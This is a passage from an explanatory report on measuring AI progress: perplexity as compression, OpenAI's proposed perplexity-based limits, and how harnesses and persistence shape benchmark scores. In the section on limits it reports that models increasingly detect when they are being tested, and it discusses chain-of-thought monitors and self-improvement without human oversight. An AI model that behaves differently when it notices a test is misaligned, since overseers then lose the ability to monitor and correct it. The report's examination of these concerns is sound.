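The four surprises add up to 4.61, so their average, which is the log-perplexity of this line, is 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or 3.16. Someone who had to pick each token from 3.16 equally likely options would be just as uncertain on average. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the values on OpenAI's chart are averages of natural logarithms. They are therefore measured in nats per token, and one nat equals 1.44 bits.

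### Why better prediction is better compression

Pachocki calls a language model a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. A method called arithmetic coding shows why the two are exactly equivalent. It divides the number line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, each as long as that token's probability. The segment for "return" is 0.5 long. The method then divides that segment in the same way for the second token, and so on. After four tokens, the remaining segment is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.01 long.

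Any number inside that segment identifies the whole line of code, and writing one down takes about log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, plus a bit or two of overhead. Storing the line as plain text would take 160 bits. A receiver who has the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the tokens. A better predictor leaves a longer segment, which needs fewer bits. Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in L bits has in effect given that text a probability of 2^(−L).

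OpenAI's scores can therefore be read as file sizes. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, a million tokens of its code would compress to about 179 kilobytes. At 0.76, they would compress to about 137. (These figures leave out the model itself, which is far larger than either file.)

Compression is linked to intelligence because a compressor saves space by finding patterns, and deeper patterns save more. A program that finds only repeated digits will barely shrink a long table of planetary positions, but one that has found the laws of motion can store a few starting positions and recalculate the rest. Understanding helps compress text in the same way, since the last line of a proof is easier to predict after following the argument. Because of this link, Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, has offered prize money since 2006 for better compression of a fixed extract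 from Wikipedia.

Some evidence supports the link across developers. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty openly available models from several organisations. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models got better at compressing text. Those models were far weaker than today's, and the pattern may not continue beyond the range tested.

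But much of what a compressor saves has little to do with understanding. In 1,000 tokens of code, for example, 990 might be routine and ten might depend on understanding an algorithm. If a new model raises the probability of each of those ten tokens from 1% to 50%, the log-perplexity falls by 0.039 (10 × ln 50 / 1,000). It falls by the same amount if the new model never understands the algorithm but learns the team's naming and formatting habits, raising probabilities across the whole text by an average of 4%. The drop in log-perplexity therefore doesn't show whether the model has become better at understanding the code or at matching the team's style.

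### OpenAI's published series

OpenAI's test data is a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists perplexities converted from the scores that OpenAI and Microsoft have stated in words.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability OpenAI associates with this level |
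| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | productive use of chain of thought |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | none stated |
| OpenAI's models below 0.8 | under 0.80 | under 2.23 | "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking mathematical results |
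| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | further abilities, not yet known |

Microsoft places the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol close to its own score of 0.819, where lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) describes where several other models fall on the chart. GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 is close to GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025. Scores improve again from GPT-5.3 onwards and are much lower by GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased internal model scores lower still.

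Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The total fall along the first line was roughly 0.08, no more than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone.

A small drop in prediction error can accompany a large gain in ability. Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, perplexity fell by only a fifth, and the typical chance the model assigned to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. Over the same range, OpenAI's models went from chatting to solving open problems in mathematics.

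Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of prediction error. The thresholds accurately record where abilities appeared, and a model with lower error probably can do more, but no one could have worked out from the error levels alone where a particular ability would appear.

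A second problem is that two things can improve together without one causing the other, just as children grow taller and learn to read because they get older. Nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so thezvi doubts that lower log-perplexity caused the jump in mathematics. Thirteen models from one company are not enough evidence to tell whether it did. Raschka is more impressed and finds it fascinating how well the measure still correlates with perceived performance, though he would like to see it plotted against training computation as well as dates.

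### What the measure leaves out

Log-perplexity measures how well a base model predicts each token of a text without writing out any reasoning first. If the next token begins the answer to 387 × 462, the model has to assign it a probability immediately. It might reach 178,794 nearly every time if it could first write out the partial products, but the test doesn't allow that. A developer could therefore train the model to work through such problems and raise its success rate from 5% to 99% without improving its log-perplexity.

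Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's admission that chain of thought leaves perplexity unchanged "even though it leads to a drastic increase in capabilities". Giving the model a web browser, a proof checker, or a harness that lets it work for three days also makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. Reinforcement learning isn't counted either, because it starts after the developer has measured the base model. thezvi concludes that the measure leaves out at least half of what matters, and points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

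Log-perplexity is narrower than intelligence per query, which includes a fixed amount of thinking. Pachocki replies that later techniques mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. He argues that GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, and that OpenAI built its reasoning models by developing that ability. On this account, log-perplexity measures a model's potential, and post-training determines how much of it users see.

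This is a reasonable way to think about a base model, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a developer can discover potential only by finding a way to elicit it. If a new technique made a five-year-old base model much more useful, Pachocki could say the ability had been there all along, and a critic could say the technique had created it. The base model's log-perplexity would be the same in either case, so it couldn't settle the disagreement.

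### Tokenisers and training data

Two models that predict equally well can get different scores if they use different tokenisers. Suppose a different tokeniser split "return total / count" into two tokens instead of four, and its model also gave the whole line a probability of 1%. The total surprise would still be 4.61, but the average per token would double from 1.15 to 2.30.

Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the problem. The line is 20 bytes long and takes 6.6 bits, so both models score 0.33 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte instead. His warning that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable is so mostly an argument for a better unit, although PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* presents it as an objection. Microsoft could compare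 its own model directly only because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had OpenAI's permission to use the test data.

OpenAI's own series may have a version of this problem, because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut a text into fewer, longer tokens. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could hide some real progress after GPT-4. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain the steep fall in 2026.

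Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it reasons better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they judged that they couldn't compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset, and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. The differences in data were also the larger source of progress, at least at this small scale. Better data improved efficiency twelvefold over the period, and better methods improved it 3.7-fold.

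This matters for OpenAI's series because the test consists entirely of code. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include in the training data as one of the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. A developer that wanted better programming assistants would naturally add more, and its models' scores on this test would improve faster than their general ability. Newer models may also know programming libraries that appear in the snapshot but didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki accepts that scores on code are a weak guide to what early models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do overall. He hopes greater transparency will lead developers to measures that transfer between laboratories. thezvi doesn't think the wait for such measures matters much, since for now the useful information is how quickly each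 developer's own models improve.

### A small test with an unknown floor

OpenAI also acknowledges that the amount of test data is small. How much this matters depends on the number of tokens. If surprise varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats, which is plausible for code, a test of 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.02 nats, a quarter of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With a million tokens, the error would be 0.002. The real error is larger because tokens from the same file are not independent. But every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult file raises all their scores and largely cancels out when they are compared. A small test can probably still rank the models correctly. Its narrowness is more of a concern, because a model's score on one company's code is weak evidence of how well it understands chemistry or law.

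No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some tokens are unpredictable in principle. For example, a programmer might name a variable "total" or "sum" on a whim. The entropy of a text is the average surprise that would remain for a perfect predictor, and nobody knows its value for OpenAI's code. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages, and could only narrow the entropy of English to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

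The unknown floor determines how far the models have come. Only the part of the error above the floor can be eliminated, so the same fall from 0.99 to 0.76 could mean very different things:

| If the lowest possible value is | Share of avoidable error eliminated since GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 23% |
| 0.30 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 47% |
| 0.65 | 68% |

OpenAI expects its models to reach 0.68–0.70, so it presumably believes the floor is lower than that. Pachocki predicts that progress will appear to slow as models approach the floor, while smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The example of the 1,000 tokens gives a reason to believe him, because once a model has learned all the easy patterns, any further improvement has to come from the few tokens that require real understanding. But if the curve flattened next year, Pachocki could say models were near the floor and still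 becoming much more intelligent, and log-perplexity alone couldn't prove him wrong.

### Is the acceleration real?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. The tokeniser change could have made the curve look too flat in the years after GPT-4, and a shift towards code in the training data could have made it look too steep in 2026. Together, these two effects would produce the kind of bend that Cotra and Denain found.

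The timing is evidence that most of the bend is real. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026. The slope changes at almost exactly that time. In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI automating the work.

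OpenAI could largely settle the question by measuring the same 13 models' prediction error, in bits per byte, on novels, medical papers and legal judgments. If the bend were of similar size in all three kinds of text, neither the tokeniser nor the extra code could explain it.

### Accurate prediction and true answers

According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers raise a different objection, that low prediction error does not prove a model is accurate. A language model learns to predict what people write. If most writers on a subject repeat the same myth, the best predictor will give the myth a high probability. Likewise, real codebases contain bugs, so a perfect predictor of code would predict bugs too.

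This is a good reason not to treat log-perplexity as a measure of reliability, but a weaker reason to doubt that it reflects intelligence. Predicting where a programmer will make a mistake requires a good understanding of what the programmer was trying to do, and post-training can then teach the model to write the correct version.

### Using prediction error as a limit

Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. An industry standard would set the first limit and the milestone required to pass it, and further limits would follow.

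He argues for urgency because monitoring may fall behind. He expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. AI could also start producing fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and he doubts that safety research would speed up enough to keep pace.

OpenAI's follow-up statement, the source of the phrase "model IQ", extends this to limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. The company argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants exactly what they want, if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To go beyond the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

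Log-perplexity is an awkward measure for a limit set relative to people, because no point on its scale marks the human level. People can take the same kind of test, but their scores are a poor reference point because language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in the early 2020s, when hardly anyone considered the models more intelligent overall. OpenAI would therefore need other tests to compare a model with people, and it says in its statement that perplexity should be used "alongside other evaluations".

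A limit on log-perplexity is useful for restraining pretraining because a developer can track the measure throughout a training run and stop before anyone has turned the base model into a product. Unlike a limit on computation, it also stays equally strict when training becomes more efficient. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, a computation limit would allow a far better model than its designers intended. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to computation alone for this reason, in a comment that thezvi quoted.

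But a developer at the limit could still increase capability in every other way, such as by improving its reinforcement learning, giving the model better tools, letting it think for longer, or running a million copies. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted something close to the base model of GPT-5.2. The limit would also have no effect on companies that refused to sign up, and Hindustan Times questions whether rivals and the developers of open-weight models would accept one.

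A limit would also change developers' incentives, because they usually want their models to score as well as possible but would want a worse score near the limit. A company could leave out training data that resembles the test, then teach the model that material in a later stage that isn't measured. Pachocki notes that algorithmic progress can blur the distinction between training phases, so companies might disagree in good faith about which version of a model is the base model. An outside examiner would probably need access to the training process and test text the developer had never seen. Reuters found that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki also hasn't named a value or a date for the first limit.

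### How other developers responded

Microsoft quickly followed OpenAI's example. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Suleyman supported the initiative, published the score for MAI-2 Base and promised to keep sharing Microsoft's pretraining progress on a common test set, but he did not commit Microsoft to a limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on, and urged other companies to publish their scores.

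On 30 November, thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their pretraining loss curves, but thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December because of legal restrictions on what a company can say after listing on the stock market. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that the company's pretraining loss has also fallen over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and says he is eager to work on shared measures.

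Kaplan is more cautious about using prediction error, or loss, as a limit. He emphasises that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and he argues that a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. In his view, the main purpose of such a system is to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, from happening without human oversight.

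## How much of a score comes from the harness and tools?

Unlike log-perplexity, test scores depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. How much we can learn about the model from that 37-point gain depends on what the second harness did for it.

### What a harness does

A language model stores nothing between requests, so each request has to include any information it needs about earlier steps. The harness puts that text together. In a game, for example, the harness writes out the current board, adds a record of earlier moves, sends both to the model and finds the move in the reply. It then makes the move, adds the result to the record and repeats the process.

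A long game produces more text than a model can read at once, so the harness has to leave some of it out. The simplest method, rolling truncation, deletes the oldest turns. Compaction instead replaces them with a summary that the model writes. A harness can also prompt the model to include notes to itself in its replies.

A harness's designers must separately decide whether to save the model's private chain of thought. If the harness saves only the visible reply, the model can later see that it clicked on a blue square, for example, but not why. A harness can avoid this by sending the earlier reasoning back with each new request. It can also give the model tools, such as a sandbox, which is an isolated computer where the model can run programs it has written.

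Deleting part of a model's history doesn't always lower its score, because the model can sometimes look up what was deleted. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested a small OpenAI model on artificial episodes in which it saw a fact early and had to pick it out of ten options much later. The model succeeded every time with the full history, and in all 200 episodes where the harness had deleted the fact but the model could look it up again. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded in 15 of 200, about as often as it would by guessing. A small Claude model showed the same contrast. Deleting history should therefore do the most damage when a model has to remember a conclusion it worked out itself.

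### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 consists almost entirely of such tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that the nonprofit invented for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the objects or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation tried every game on ten members of the public and considered including it only if at least two of them finished it. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores for frontier models come from 55 others, which the foundation calls semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers during testing.

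The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needed:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the formula in this form. The foundation's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The levels of a five-level game have weights of 1 to 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, for the game.

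Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for an hour or run a thousand simulations between two moves without lowering its score. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience a system needs with a game, but not how much computation it uses.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these results for the semi-private games (costs are rounded):

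| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

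The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps the boards and the model's visible replies, discards the private reasoning, and deletes the oldest turns once the record passes 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 boards. People need about 50 actions for one level of a public game called vc33, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model reaches the end. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve the private reasoning between requests and compact the conversation when it gets long.

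Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Better memory helped more than any amount of extra thinking before each move. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens.

In the bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61 points. Compaction probably accounts for most of that gain. Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

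Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### Which features make the difference

OpenAI had noticed the problem before Astra's release. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers were puzzled that Sol could finish a Pokémon game but barely play these much smaller ones. They read through its attempts and saw that it was working out each game anew after every move. When they retained its reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote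 only a sixth as many output tokens. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. (People can score well below 100% because the baseline leaves out anyone who didn't finish the level, and squaring punishes wasted moves.)

OpenAI sells the interface that provides these two settings, and it measured only their combined effect. Lencevicius separated them for a Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games:

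| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deleted (Standard) | yes | discarded | 9.2 |
| summarised | yes | discarded | 63.1 |
| summarised | no | discarded | 36.3 |
| summarised (Provider Adapter) | no | sent back | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap without sending the model its earlier reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, and sending back the reasoning more than made up for that loss. This suggests that the three features can partly replace one another, and that the score depends on whether the model's discoveries are preserved in some form.

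The exact shares are unreliable. Lencevicius chose games on which the adapter was already known to help, and counted only one run for each combination of game and harness, although two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. In the third row, he replaced one run after a technical failure. Keeping the original run would have raised the average from 36.3 to 49.7. The large effect of replacing truncation is the most reliable finding, since it fits the results for both OpenAI models.

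### Claude Opus 5 with a computer

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. Strands is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Its harness gives the model memory by saving every board to a log file it can search, and also lets it write and run programs and plan several moves at a time.

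The two scores almost certainly come from different games. Strands counts 734 scripts "across 25 games", which is the size of the public set, while official scores use the semi-private set. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap, and it isn't clear which set is harder. The foundation's paper described the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

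A bigger concern is that developers can study the public games while they design a harness, and the games may also have been in a model's training data. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on these games by replaying human moves, to show how little a perfect public score means. It keeps public scores off its official leaderboard for the same reason.

The choice of harness can change Opus 5's score by about 60 points on the same games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compares Tycho, a human-guided harness, with harnesses that Opus 5 wrote for itself. Opus 5 scored 100% on every public game with Tycho, but averaged 40% on twenty of those games with its own harnesses. Those harnesses relied mostly on programs Opus 5 had written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game, whereas Tycho's reported totals imply at least 600 calls.

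### Does the harness reveal ability or supply it?

A harness may reveal ability that the model already had, or it may supply part of the ability, as a calculator does for someone who can't do long division. One way to tell is to give similar harnesses to different models. Strong models should still do much better than weak ones if the harness mostly reveals ability, but they should all score about the same if it supplies the ability.

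The evidence suggests that the memory features help a model use ability it already has rather than supplying that ability. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3%, while Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The games were different, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Gemini 3.8 Flash, using Google's equivalent, won only 9 of the 25 public games.

The action counts point the same way. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A summary of past moves contains nothing about the game that the model hasn't already discovered, and ARC Prize gives models no code tools by default. Astra therefore had to decide for itself what to try and what the results meant. Trying moves at random would have used far more actions than people need. (This efficiency was not cheap. Astra's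 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.)

The adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play these games. ARC Prize still has a reason to report the Standard score, because it believes a future general AI should succeed under the conditions of that harness, where the model receives everything it needs and has to decide what to write down. Taking poor notes is a weakness in a model, even if its developer can work around it.

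Code tools are more like a calculator, because they do calculations for the model. A search program can check thousands of positions between two moves without any of those checks counting as actions. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that includes a sandbox. Astra wrote a maze solver, then a combat solver, then a program that predicted the movements of guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no computer to program. But Astra devised the methods itself, since it wrote the programs that the sandbox ran.

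People can also build the method into the harness. Researchers at Duke University built such a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that the gains from such hand-built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

The calculator reading fits best when ordinary software can do most of the task. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, Gowda (2026) tested nine models on instructions for editing a 3D scene. When the models had to identify the objects in an instruction without help, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, was right 5% of the time and the best frontier model 68%. Gowda then had conventional software identify the objects before using the model. Eight of the nine models, including the smallest, all scored 91%, and the other scored 86%.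 Scores for naming unlabelled shapes, which the software couldn't do, still ranged from 67% to 100%. The test had only 88 items, but this pattern is what we would expect if the ability were in the software.

Lehmann and Vahdati also had some models play using harnesses built by other models. Sol's harnesses did not help two weaker OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, and Sol scored close to zero in harnesses built by Claude Sonnet. A high score required both a good player and a good harness, so neither accounts for a fixed percentage of the score, and it is difficult to divide an improvement between them.

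### What a simple loop can compute

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) also gives a mathematical argument that a harness can supply something the model lacks. It uses the example of a map of one-way streets. Checking whether one junction leads directly to another takes a single look at the map, but finding out whether any route connects two distant junctions is harder because it requires combining many such checks.

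A harness can check whether a route exists with a simple loop. It keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, asks the model only the easy question of which other junctions each one leads to directly, and adds any new ones to the list. If the list stops growing before it includes the destination, no route exists. For N junctions, the loop needs at most N² questions and a small amount of memory for each junction.

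Without the harness, the model has to answer the hard question itself. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps they can perform in sequence before writing a token. Gai and colleagues prove that such a model cannot solve the route problem for every map if its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For a map of 1,000 junctions, the input is a table of a million entries, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 20, so the chain would be limited to some fixed multiple of 20 tokens. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed but unproven conjecture, which implies that no circuit of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers can solve every route problem.

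Frontier models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A longer chain of thought lets a model do more of the search itself. In one of the researchers' experiments, small models had to simplify arithmetic expressions in 20 steps. Models trained to write out only a few of the steps did badly alone but well in a harness that checked each step. Those trained to write out 19 or 20 steps did equally well without the harness.

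The same pattern appeared in competition mathematics. A harness raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from about 31% to 43.6% by calling it 85 times and combining its attempts into better ones. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate the whole process in a single answer, it reached at most about 36%, but a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Harnesses with up to seven calls brought no clear gain for another 4-billion-parameter model, which was built specifically to write proofs. Making a model larger or letting it think for longer can therefore replace some of what a harness adds.

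### Harnesses that models build

A stronger model can put its own understanding of a task into a harness for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this with four benchmarks that test reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers and could call the weaker model. It wrote a harness, looked at which questions the weaker model still got wrong, and kept revising until it judged the harness good enough. The researchers then ran the finished version on all 3,900 questions.

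The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 91%, without any training. Most of the gain came from sorting questions by type, handing parts of the reasoning to ordinary code and enforcing the answer format. Longer reasoning contributed much less. On one benchmark, the builders found rules that could answer the questions outright. The remaining errors were concentrated in the hardest questions, such as those about what one person thinks another believes about a third person.

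The builder did much of the understanding in advance and stored it as code, so GPT-5.4-mini did not itself become nearly twice as good at understanding people. This approach probably worked because the benchmarks repeat a limited number of question types. Nobody can write down the rules of an unfamiliar game beforehand, which would explain why Sol's harnesses did not help Terra and Luna.

The distinction between model and harness is less clear when a model builds its own harness. In Lehmann and Vahdati's study, GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with harnesses it had built. Nobody had given it a strategy for the games, so it seems fair to credit the model with the result. Improving a harness proved harder than building one. Across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, two rounds of revision raised the average score on games the models hadn't used for development by only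 2.8 points, which was within the margin of error.

### Where the harness matters less

On coding tasks, the harness affects recent models' scores much less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 77.6% of a set of coding tasks in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and 80.9% by Anthropic's own figures. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores were 74.2% and 76.2%. The older GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8%, depending on the harness. The survey also found that a minimal harness with well-chosen basic tools can do nearly as well as an elaborate one.

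These comparisons are between good harnesses, none of which removes the model's memory as the Standard harness does. Lost memory also matters less in programming, because most of the work is saved in files. A model can reopen a file to check what a function does, just as the model in Lencevicius's episodes could look up a deleted fact.

Changing only the harness moved Claude Opus's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that usually take several steps and tools to answer (Starace, 2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*). Before testing several models, Starace registered the prediction that harnesses would matter less as models improved. On the harder questions, however, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses.

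## What do persistence, speed and many copies add?

A harness that preserves a model's memory lets it work on one task for days. The model's owner can also start the same task fifty times and keep the attempt that worked, or divide a large job among many copies. These methods can greatly increase what the system achieves without changing the model.

### Persistence and the hazard rate

A longer task gives a model more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes this in the simplest way, by assuming that the chance of failing in the next hour stays the same throughout a task, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. The hours are those a skilled person would need, as in METR's time horizons.

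Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so a model has a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. If that horizon is T, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

A model with a ten-hour horizon completes half of all ten-hour tasks and a quarter of twenty-hour tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. For a model with horizon T, the longest task it can complete at a success rate p is T × ln p / ln 0.5, which is 0.32T for 80%, 0.15T for 90% and 0.0145T for 99%. The ten-hour model is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes.

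Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, and a failure at any step ruins the whole task. A model that fails in 10% of hours has a half-life of 6.6 hours, while one that fails in 1% of hours has a half-life of 69 hours. A model can therefore become much more persistent just by reasoning a little better at each step, which makes improvements in persistence and reasoning hard to separate.

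The formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number per model and METR's has two. It was less accurate about reliability. It implies that an 80% horizon is about a third as long as a 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on its method, reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. The formula suits people even less. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, and they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.)

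In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table applies these estimates to a model and a person, each with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

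| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | under 1 second |

The bottom row shows the risk of using the formula so far from the data. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, according to Ord, and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Nobody really knows how long a task today's models can complete with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

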